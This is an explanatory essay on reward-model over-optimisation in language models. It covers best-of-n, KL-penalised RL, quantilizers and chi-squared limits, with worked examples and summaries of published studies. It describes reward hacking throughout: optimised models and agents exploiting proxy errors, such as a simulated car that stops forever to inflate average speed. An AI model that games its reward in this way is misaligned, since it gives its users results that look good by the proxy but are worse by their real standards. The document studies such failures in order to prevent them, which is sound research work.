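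## How far can a proxy be pushed before it does worse than no optimisation?

Optimising a proxy harder may raise true utility to a peak and then lower it. The result is worse than no optimisation only past the break-even point, where true utility drops below its starting level. Language models are well suited to finding both points, because researchers can control how hard they optimise a model and compare the result with the model they started with. But researchers often call any fall from the peak "over-optimisation" or "reward hacking", even if the model is still much better than it was at the start.

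### Two ways to optimise a language model

The proxy is usually a reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers train the reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. It can then score any answer.

The simplest way to use these scores is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. With n = 1 there is no optimisation. Reinforcement learning instead trains the language model itself, so that it becomes more likely to write answers the reward model scores highly. Developers often add a penalty, covered in the next section, for moving too far from the starting model.

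Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the optimised model has moved from the starting model. For each answer, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely the optimised model is to give it than the starting model was, then average this over the optimised model's answers. If nothing has changed, the KL divergence is 0. If the model now always gives an answer that it used to give 2% of the time, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n if no two answers have the same score, which gives 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

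KL divergence measures how much a model's behaviour has changed, but not how much of the change served the proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to optimise the proxy to the same degree. The same KL divergence can therefore mean strong optimisation with best-of-n and weak optimisation with reinforcement learning.

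### An example with three answers

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) gives an example in which a language model has only three possible answers to a question.

| Answer | Chance that the starting model gives it | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

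The proxy score gives 60% weight to the true score and 40% to an irrelevant feature that C has a lot of. It correctly ranks A above B but puts C slightly above both. Across the starting model's answers, the correlation between proxy and true score is still about 0.88 because C is rare.

Under best-of-n, the system returns B only if all n answers are B, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. It returns C if at least one answer is C, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Otherwise it returns A. The expected true score is therefore

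0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

| n | Chance of returning C | Expected true score | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 | Starting model |
| 4 | 8% | 0.844 | Peak |
| 18 | 30% | 0.748 | Last n above the starting model |
| 19 | 32% | 0.741 | First n below it |
| 100 | 87% | 0.466 | |
| No limit | 100% | 0.4 | |

The first few samples help because they make B unlikely. By n = 4, the system returns B less than 6% of the time, so there is little left to gain from avoiding it, while the chance of C keeps growing. But best-of-n still beats the starting model up to n = 18, more than four times the best number of samples. The expected proxy score rises with every added sample, so someone looking only at the proxy would notice neither the peak nor the break-even point.

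The gap between the peak and the break-even point depends mostly on how rare C is. If C's probability falls from 2% to 0.02%, with A and B still equally likely, the peak moves only from n = 4 to n = 11, but the break-even point moves from about 19 samples to about 1,800. This is because each extra sample roughly halves the chance of returning B, however rare C is, while the number of samples it takes to find C grows in proportion to its rarity.

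There might also be no break-even point. If C's true score were 0.8, the starting model's average would be 0.751. The expected true score would peak at 0.885 with n = 7, then decline towards 0.8 without ever falling below the baseline. With enough samples, best-of-n always returns the answer the proxy scores highest, so unlimited optimisation is worse than none exactly when that answer's true score is below the starting model's average.

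Gans's own calculation is for reinforcement learning with a penalty on the KL divergence. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(proxy score/λ), where λ is the size of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. As λ shrinks to zero, the model ends up giving only C, and its true score again falls to 0.4. Before that, the true score peaks at about 0.862, higher than under best-of-n. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so C always beats A. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences in proxy score, and C's score is only 0.02 above A's. The break-even point comes when 1/λ is about four times its value at the peak.

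### Measured curves

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements, using language models from the GPT-3 series. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" score as the true reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

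The following formulas fitted the results well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α describes how much the proxy helps at first and β how quickly the benefit wears off. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. With larger reward models, β was smaller and the gold score peaked higher. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

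Gao and colleagues use "over-optimisation" to mean a fall in the gold score from its peak. But they set the starting model's average score to 0, so their formulas also imply a break-even point, where the gold score falls back to that of the starting model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to 0 at d = α/β, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The break-even point is therefore at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, it is at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

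For best-of-n, quadrupling the KL divergence takes many more samples. The formula puts the break-even point at about n = 740 if the peak is at n = 10, and at about n = 5 million if the peak is at n = 100. So even with 60,000 samples, a model that followed the formula would be worse than the starting model only if it had peaked by about n = 32.

These break-even points are much less certain than the peaks. Both formulas keep falling indefinitely after the peak, and Gao and colleagues describe the eventual loss as unbounded. But if answers have a maximum length, their number is finite, and with enough samples best-of-n returns the ones with the highest proxy scores. The curve must then level off at the true score of those answers, which could be above or below the baseline.

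Random noise alone wouldn't make the gold score fall. If the gold score and the noise are independent and follow normal distributions with the same variance, an answer whose proxy score is one point higher has, on average, a gold score half a point higher. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model might still give longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped being useful.

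If so, training a new reward model on fresh answers should help. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers cover the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, the final score is βd ln k higher than with a single round. The peak and the break-even point would both be k times as far away. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round add up to d. They expect it to hold only up to some value of k.

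The gold score is itself a proxy for what people want. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With one sample, the system returned a ramble about mussels. With 10 samples it returned "A sponge", with 100 a description of a tornado, and with 30,000 a description of a pothole. The gold model scored the pothole answer 0.55 and the sponge answer 0.48. Answers could therefore get worse by human standards even when the gold score curve looks safe, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work.

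### How often does true reward fall?

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues looked for falls in true reward in a wide range of small simulated worlds, such as grids in which an agent has to reach a corner. For each world, they drew a true reward and an unrelated reward at random, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. Over 30,400 data points, true reward fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

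The 19.3% figure counts every experiment that fell from its peak, however small the fall. An experiment that ended below its starting point, a policy that acts at random, must also have fallen from its peak, so at most 19.3% of the experiments ended up worse than random. The share may be far lower, because a random policy is easy to beat. The figure also depends on how the proxies were mixed, so it is weak evidence of how often proxies fail in practice.

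Karwowski and colleagues also give a more general, geometric explanation of why optimising a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so the possible policies form a solid with flat sides. Each reward increases steadily in one direction across the solid, and the proxy's direction differs from that of the true reward. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. But eventually the policy reaches a side of the solid. It can then raise the proxy only by moving along that side, which might lower the true reward.

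For example, suppose a policy has two coordinates, x and y. Neither can be negative, and 2x + y can be at most 6. The proxy is x + y, true reward is x, and the agent starts at (1, 1). It first raises both coordinates equally until it reaches the boundary at (2, 2), so true reward doubles from 1 to 2. From there, it can raise x + y only by giving up one unit of x for every two units of y it gains. At (1, 4), true reward is back to its starting value of 1, and any further optimisation does worse than none. The proxy reaches its maximum at (0, 6), where true reward is 0.

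Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to decide when to stop, given a maximum angle between the proxy and the true reward. The agent stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below a threshold, which is the length of the proxy's direction times the sine of that maximum angle. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance on the way to the boundary but only 0.45 along it, so the agent stops at (2, 2), the peak.

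Now suppose true reward is y instead of x. The angle to the proxy is still 45 degrees, so the rule again stops the agent at (2, 2), but moving along the boundary would have raised true reward from 2 to 6. The rule is designed to prevent a fall in any true reward within the given angle, so it stops the agent even when most of them might have continued to rise.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall from the peak, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Someone who only wanted to do better than the starting policy could stop later. For instance, when true reward is x, the agent could go almost as far as (1, 4).

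### Possible shapes of the curve

True reward doesn't have to rise at first as optimisation increases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four curves it can follow under best-of-n and similar methods. Which one occurs depends on how true reward changes from the answers with the lowest proxy scores to those with the highest.

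| Curve as n grows | True score near the bottom of the ranking | True score near the top | Compared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rising | Rising | Always better |
| Rise, then fall | Rising | Falling | Better at first, and possibly throughout |
| Fall, then rise | Falling | Rising | Worse at first, but may overtake it |
| Steady decline | Falling | Falling | Always worse |

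Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall "reward hacking" and the peak the "hacking threshold". Optimising past the threshold is a mistake, but it doesn't by itself make the model worse than it was at the start.

Mild optimisation can do more harm than strong optimisation, because the average true score can fall before it rises. Suppose the proxy ranks three answers, from lowest to highest, with true scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, and the starting model gives them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The starting average is 0.508. Choosing the answer the proxy ranks highest from n = 4 samples lowers the average to 0.450, its lowest point. From n = 13 the average is above the baseline, and it keeps rising towards 0.9. Someone who stopped at four samples to be safe would have chosen the worst possible n. Goldilocks' Law doesn't exclude this, because it only guarantees that some proxy helps at first.

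Khalaf and colleagues also claim to prove that the curve never changes direction more than once. This holds if the true score changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, but not in general. Suppose an answer's true score is 1 if its proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The average true score starts at 0.401, rises to 0.607 at n = 3, falls to 0.053 at n = 45, and then rises towards 1. Best-of-n is worse than the starting model from n = 9 to n = 512 and better after that, so there is no single break-even point.

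HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the peak by finding where the curve is flat. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. The true scores could perhaps come from a stronger model that is too expensive to use every time. If the curve turns more than once, a flat point might be a trough or a minor peak, so a developer should also compare the result with the starting model.

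One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy that agreed with the true score except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. Even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of answers, from about n = 50 ordinary best-of-n did noticeably worse than a version that sometimes picks lower-scoring answers. That version achieved about 10% more true reward. The experiment compared two optimised systems, so it doesn't imply that ordinary best-of-n did worse than the starting model.

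### Errors among the top-scoring answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain mathematically why a proxy's errors at the top of the scale do so much damage. They consider reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and scale true quality and proxy scores so that the starting model's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on each. After training, an answer with proxy score u has weight proportional to e^(u/λ), where λ is again the size of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, the tenth of answers with the highest proxy scores make up 63% of what the trained model writes and the bottom half make up less than 1%, so mistakes about the bottom half hardly matter. They find that a proxy that ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly can be nearly as good as a perfect one at moderate KL divergence.

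They also calculate the effect of a proxy that reverses the order of the best answers, and describe the result as a collapse. But how far the score falls depends on how many answers the proxy reverses. If it reverses the top 10%, the answer it scores highest is at the 90th percentile of true quality, so unlimited optimisation leads to a score of 0.9. That is below the peak but far above the starting average of 0.5. The model would end up worse than it started only if the proxy reversed more than half of all answers. Confusing excellent answers with very good ones is therefore much less harmful than giving the highest score to a terrible answer, as the proxy does with C in Gans's example.

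Zhang and colleagues tested their theory with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. One criterion was that an answer about a patient with serious symptoms should say urgent imaging is needed. GPT-4.1 wrote the first rubrics, then refined them by looking for differences between answers that were already very good. Refinement raised the rubrics' accuracy from 40.3% to 47.9% on pairs of high-quality answers to 1,000 random training prompts, with ties counted as errors.

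The starting model beat a stronger model in 10.8% of comparisons on medical questions. Training with the first rubrics raised this to 21.7%, and training with the refined rubrics raised it to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 was also the judge and might have favoured models trained on its rubrics, but scores on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by experts, rose in the same order, from 0.17 to 0.30 to 0.35. So optimising even the weaker proxy was much better than no optimisation. When training went on for longer, models with the weaker rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly from that peak, while those with the best rubrics kept their gains for much longer.

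### Errors that help

Some errors can even make a proxy better to optimise than the true reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues show this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) for policy gradient, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. They measure how much, and how quickly, training raises true reward above the starting model's.

In the simplest version of their setup, training changes how strongly the model favours an answer at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. The advantage is the answer's score minus the model's current average score. Suppose an excellent answer scores 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and has a probability of 30%, and all the others score −1. The average is −0.44, so the advantages are 1.44 and 1.24. The push towards the mediocre answer is then about 26 times as strong, because the model gives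 it more often. The model soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, and it can take arbitrarily long to switch to the excellent one.

If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, the model goes straight to the excellent answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved grows without limit as the excellent answer's starting probability shrinks. By the same reasoning, a bad answer with a middling proxy score can do harm even if it never has the highest proxy score, because the model can get stuck on it.

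They tested a practical version of this with prompts that set two requirements, such as starting the answer with a verb, and the aim was to meet both. When one requirement was much easier for the starting model than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding it only for meeting both could lead it to learn both. But when the requirements were about equally easy, both schemes usually worked, and in some cases the model learned only with partial credit.

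Shang and colleagues also classify some errors as benign, including wrong scores for answers that the starting model hardly ever gives. Their theorem holds for a fixed amount of training, and the longer the training, the rarer the answer must be, with the required probability shrinking exponentially. This is consistent with Gans's example, where answer C, which has a 2% chance, is fairly harmless with four samples but disastrous with a hundred. An error can therefore be called benign only for a stated amount of optimisation.

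Reward models are usually tested by how often they rank answers correctly, with every mistake weighted equally. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each and compared the reward models' accuracy with the gain in true reward, which they measured using another reward model. They also tried a version of accuracy that excludes mistakes their theory classes as harmless. This version usually predicted the gains better, but its correlation with them was still below 0.4, and negative in some settings. A developer can't tell from a reward model's accuracy how far it can be optimised before answers become worse than the starting model's. To find that point, the developer has to compare optimised answers with the starting model's, using a better standard than the proxy.

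## Do bounded optimisers do better?

If nobody knows where the break-even point is, one option is to limit the optimiser in advance. A bounded optimiser improves a proxy only up to a limit on its effort, on the proxy score it aims for, or on how far it moves from a base policy. The base policy is the known policy that optimisation starts from, such as what human workers do now, so it is also a natural baseline to compare the result with.

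### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a bounded optimiser called a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective doesn't include avoiding a crash. A maximiser would look for the most profitable strategy, which might involve causing a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base policy, such as what human traders do. It ranks that policy's actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to how often the policy takes them. With q = 0.1, it imitates the most profitable tenth of the traders' behaviour. With q = 1, it only imitates the base policy, and as q shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring action that the base policy ever takes.

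A quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the base policy does, because it drops the actions outside the top fraction and scales up the rest to fill the gap. Let D(a) and Q(a) be the probabilities that the base policy and the quantilizer take action a, and let c(a) be a cost of that action that the proxy ignores, which is zero or more. Then

expected cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a)

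= (1/q) × the base policy's expected cost.

If human traders cause a crash one day in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer causes one at most one day in 100,000. Nobody has to know what the hidden costs are or which actions have them. (Best-of-n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q.)

In Gans's example from the previous section, a language model gives answers A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time. A, B and C have true scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the proxy ranks C first, then A, then B. A quantilizer with q between 0.02 and 0.51 therefore never returns B, and its expected true score is 0.9 − 0.01/q.

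| q | Chance of returning C | Expected true score | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 | Base policy |
| 0.51 | 4% | 0.880 | Peak |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.880 | |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.800 | |
| 0.064 | 31% | 0.743 | Break-even point |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.700 | |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.400 | |

Returning C instead of A loses 0.5, and the base policy loses 0.01 on average in this way. The 0.1-quantilizer loses 0.1, ten times as much and the most the bound allows. At q = 0.05 the bound still holds, but the quantilizer is worse than the base policy, so a limit on hidden costs doesn't guarantee improvement. If true utility is the proxy minus a hidden cost that averages k under the base policy, the quantilizer is sure to do better only if it raises the proxy by more than k(1/q − 1).

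### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires hidden costs that are never negative, so the proxy can overrate actions but not underrate them. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains what happens when actions can also have hidden benefits. Suppose half of what a company's staff do has a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden cost of 100. The average is zero, so the staff look harmless. But if the proxy ranks the harmful half first, a 0.5-quantilizer takes only harmful actions. When hidden costs and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only plain imitation has any guarantee. When hidden costs have a known maximum but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, never from anything in between. The quantilizer's guarantee is the best available when hidden benefits have a known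 maximum but hidden costs don't.

The base policy must also cause little hidden harm itself. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. That seems reasonable for a careful teacher but less so for a trading floor. If 1% of trades are fraudulent and these are the most profitable, a 0.01-quantilizer commits only fraud. If the base policy is very predictable, on the other hand, quantilizing gains nothing. When software can predict a person's next action with near certainty, the best tenth of the predicted actions is just that action again.

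Repeated use can weaken the guarantee much more. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular choices in a row, each of which the base policy makes 10% of the time. The base policy then causes the disaster once in ten billion attempts. If each choice has the highest proxy score, a 0.1-quantilizer applied to each choice separately is certain to cause the disaster. The factor of 1/q applies to each choice, so over ten choices it becomes 1/q¹⁰.

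This doesn't happen if the harm from each decision is separate, because the total is then still at most 1/q times the base policy's. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an independence assumption of this kind to extend quantilizers to sequences of decisions, and gives an algorithm that finds the resulting policy in a reasonable time. A designer could instead apply the quantilizer once to whole plans, which keeps the factor at 1/q however long the plan is. But the system can then improve much less on the base policy, because it makes one selection instead of ten.

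Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people doing each task as the base policy. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy measured how far it leaned, so a maximiser leaned until it fell over. In another, a car had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right, so the maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill. In the third, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

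The quantilizers beat the maximiser in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilizing outperforms the baselines, which is true of the maximiser but not of imitation. The failure in pinball is surprising because the theory gives a guarantee only for that task. A lack of data may be part of the reason, since a quantilizer with q = 0.01 had only about four of the 380 recorded games to learn from.

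### Aiming for enough

Another way to limit an optimiser is to make it a satisficer, which accepts any option whose proxy score reaches a set level. In the happiness and beauty example, where the world starts at (3, 3) and is worth 6, someone might ask the robot for a happiness of at least 3.5. The robot could then stop at (3.5, 3), which is worth 6.5. But it could also make the maximiser's choice, (4.25, 0), which meets the request too.

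Stuart Armstrong has made a more general version of this objection, that a satisficer may act like a maximiser. A satisficer can often reach the required level by building a maximiser or becoming one, and its rule gives it no reason not to.

An aspiration-based design aims for a particular level or range, so that overshooting is also a failure. This rules out (4.25, 0) but not (3.5, 0), which has exactly the right amount of happiness and is worth much less than the starting state. A limit on the proxy score doesn't protect features that the proxy leaves out. A modest target can even lead to drastic measures if the system is designed to make certain of meeting it. A hospital that has to keep its average wait under four hours could guarantee this by turning patients away at the door.

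A satisficer is safer if it chooses at random among the acceptable actions in proportion to how often the base policy takes them. It is then a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of the base policy's actions that are acceptable, so the bound of 1/q applies. The required score still has to be set correctly. In Gans's example, the proxy scores of C, A and B are 0.64, 0.62 and 0.48. If the required score is 0.6, the satisficer accepts A and C and achieves the best result in the table above. If it is 0.63, the satisficer accepts only C and achieves the worst.

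### Two definitions of reward hacking

Whether bounded optimisers prevent "reward hacking", as people often say, depends on how the term is defined. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as hackable, without reference to any baseline, if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

They illustrate it with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two, so the proxy is hackable. But if nobody cleaned anything before, a robot that maximises this proxy is an improvement. It makes things worse only if it replaces something better, such as a robot that already cleaned the bedroom and the kitchen.

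Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can mix its actions at random in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward rates all policies equally. Karwowski and colleagues treat rewards geometrically, as directions. If the proxy's direction differs at all from the true reward's, some small change to the policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Keeping the system near the base policy doesn't help, because such changes exist there too.

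Nearly every proxy is hackable by this definition, and bounding the optimiser does not change that. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking in practice.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a baseline, the base policy. The proxy must first be reasonable, meaning that it correlates positively with true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. Reward hacking then occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy has lower true reward than the base policy. On this definition, reward hacking begins at the break-even point, whereas Khalaf and colleagues use the term for any fall from the peak.

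This definition seems more useful for deciding whether to optimise, because it compares the result with something the designer could use instead. But it makes reward hacking relative to the base policy, so the same trained system can be hacking its reward compared with a careful base policy but not with a careless one.

### A guarantee against doing worse

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the base policy:

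true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here r is the correlation under the base policy, and each gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the actions the new policy takes, minus 1. For a quantilizer, χ² is at most 1/q − 1.

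To prove the bound, we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages and write the proxy as r times the true reward plus an error. Under the base policy, the error has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The proxy gain can therefore exceed r times the true gain by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), which rearranges to the bound.

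In Gans's example, r is about 0.88. The theorem guarantees a true score of at least 0.834 for the 0.5-quantilizer, whose actual score is 0.880, and at least 0.796 for the 0.1-quantilizer, whose actual score is 0.800. For the 0.05-quantilizer, the guaranteed score is 0.699, which is below the base policy's 0.743, so the theorem correctly does not guarantee an improvement.

The theorem suggests training a system to maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The base policy scores zero on the right-hand side of the inequality, so a policy that maximises that side can't be worse than the base policy. The penalty depends on r, which the designer may not know, but underestimating r only makes the penalty larger. The main weakness is that the bound may be too loose to show that any policy improves on the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this can happen for any r between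 0 and 1, even when another policy improves both the proxy and the true reward. The theorem also doesn't cover policies that do things the base policy never does.

Developers of language models usually penalise the KL divergence instead, which depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become. If an answer becomes 1,000 times more likely, the logarithm is 6.9, while the chi-squared divergence uses the 1,000 directly. So the chi-squared penalty is much stricter about behaviour that was very rare under the base policy.

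What the penalty compares also matters. The usual penalty compares the actions two policies take in the same situation, but small differences can add up. A system that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin than the base policy each time stays close to that policy by this measure, while the patient's blood glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on differences in actions can't in general rule out reward hacking, and recommend comparing how often each policy ends up in each situation instead. For a language model that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

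### How much the limits helped

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five simulated tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The last column shows how many strengths of the best-performing penalty gave a higher median than the base policy.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy without limits | Proxy with the best limit | Trained on true reward | Strengths that beat the base policy |
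|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 4 of 7 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 | 7 of 14 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 3 of 7 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested | 5 of 9 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 | 5 of 7 |

Optimising the proxy without limits did worse than the base policy in every task. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed, and a car learned to stop forever on a slip road, which let the cars on the motorway go faster. With the best limit, optimising the same proxy beat the base policy in every task. For traffic and glucose control, it achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on true reward. For pandemic policy it achieved only 21%, so staying close to the base policy can give up most of the possible improvement.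 Training on true reward doesn't always give the best result, though, since optimising the proxy with a limit beat it at watering tomatoes.

What it means to beat the base policy depends on what the base policy is. According to the paper's appendix, these were mostly imitations of existing practice:

- In the traffic task, the base policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
- For glucose control, it imitates a conventional automatic insulin controller that experts had tuned.
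- For pandemic policy, it imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments really used during the COVID-19 pandemic.
- The language model's base policy is a small model trained on examples of good answers.
- For the tomatoes, the researchers trained a policy on true reward and then made 10% of its actions random, to leave room for improvement.

The restricted systems did better than simulated drivers and controllers, which is weaker evidence than doing better than real ones. The last base policy also needed the true reward, which a real designer wouldn't have.

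The same problem affects the choice of limit. Laidlaw and colleagues tried many penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a designer with only a proxy can't do. Across the five best-performing penalties, 24 of the 44 strengths beat the base policy. Most of the failures came from limits that were too weak, but tightening the limit could also reduce true reward. In glucose control, true reward rose from −164.0 with the weakest limit to −47.5, then fell to −113.3 with the strictest, well below the base policy's −72.6. In theory, the strictest setting was strong enough to prevent this for any positive correlation, so the training, or its estimate of the divergence, must have fallen short of what the theorem assumes.

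The kind of limit also mattered. The usual KL penalty on actions, even at its best strength, scored −73.4 in glucose control and −12.20 in pandemic policy, almost the same as the base policies. For language models, the gains were small under both the KL and chi-squared penalties. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini, the median chi-squared model won against the base policy 52.8% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the KL penalty. One of the five KL runs won only 11.9% of its comparisons.

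### When errors are extreme

A KL penalty can fail badly if the proxy's errors are sometimes enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxies that equal true utility plus an error. The error is light-tailed if extreme values are at least exponentially rare, and heavy-tailed if they are more common than that. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can have an average proxy score as high as you like while its KL divergence from the base policy is as close to zero as you like.

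For example, suppose the chance that the base policy's proxy score exceeds t is 1/t³. A new policy behaves the same way, except that once in 100,000 times it gives an answer that scores over a million. Its average proxy score rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.0003. If the high scores are errors, true utility hardly changes.

The name "catastrophic Goodhart" is a little misleading, because it means that true utility ends up about the same as under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true utility is light-tailed, a small enough KL divergence from the base policy keeps average true utility close to what it is under that policy.

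The danger is greatest when harm is also heavy-tailed. The new policy in the example makes an event 10 trillion times more likely while barely changing the KL divergence. If that event is a financial crash instead of a harmless scoring glitch, the KL penalty offers almost no protection. The chi-squared divergence would be about 100 million, so a penalty on it would rule the policy out. A 0.1-quantilizer could make the event at most ten times more likely.

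Quantilizers and satisficers still can't turn a proxy like this into a good guide to true utility. Kwa and colleagues consider a system that picks at random among the base policy's actions whose proxy score is above some threshold. If the proxy's errors are independent of true utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true utility does, expected true utility falls back towards the base policy's average as the threshold rises, because error accounts for nearly all very high scores. If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, expected true utility instead rises without limit.

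Independence between the proxy's noise and true utility is important here. Suppose true utility follows a normal distribution with mean zero, and the proxy is accurate for very good and very bad actions but noisy for mediocre ones. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero whatever the true utility. If the noise is strong enough, the highest proxy scores still come almost entirely from mediocre actions, so selecting for high scores again ends up no better than the average action.

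Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for answers with extremely high scores. The best one they found was so unlikely under the base policy that using it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by about 13 and the average score by only around 0.02. But there are far too many possible answers to search them all. Gao and colleagues also saw true reward fall, which light-tailed, independent errors would not produce. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors in real reward models depend on true utility, so that the answers with the most inflated proxy scores are also bad in other ways.

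### Small steps and a changing proxy

All of these limits keep the proxy fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who gives the robot a new proxy at regular intervals, and find that this can lead to better outcomes than any single proxy. The happiness and beauty example shows why. Suppose the world is at (4, 2), worth 6, and has used up its whole budget. Giving up a little happiness then frees enough budget for about four times as much beauty. If the person makes beauty the proxy and lets the robot raise it by half a unit at a time, true utility goes from 6 to 6.34, then 6.59, then 6.62, which is almost the maximum of 6.64. The next step would bring it back to 6, so the person has to stop the robot or change the proxy again before then.

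The person only needs to know which feature is more worth having at the moment, and never has to write down true utility in full. But the steps have to be small, since a single step of two units would take the world from (4, 2) to (2, 4), with no gain. The person also has to notice what the proxy omits before it is gone, keep the power to change the robot's instructions, and be able to reverse mistakes. In the model, beauty comes back as soon as someone asks for it, unlike a demolished building or an extinct species.

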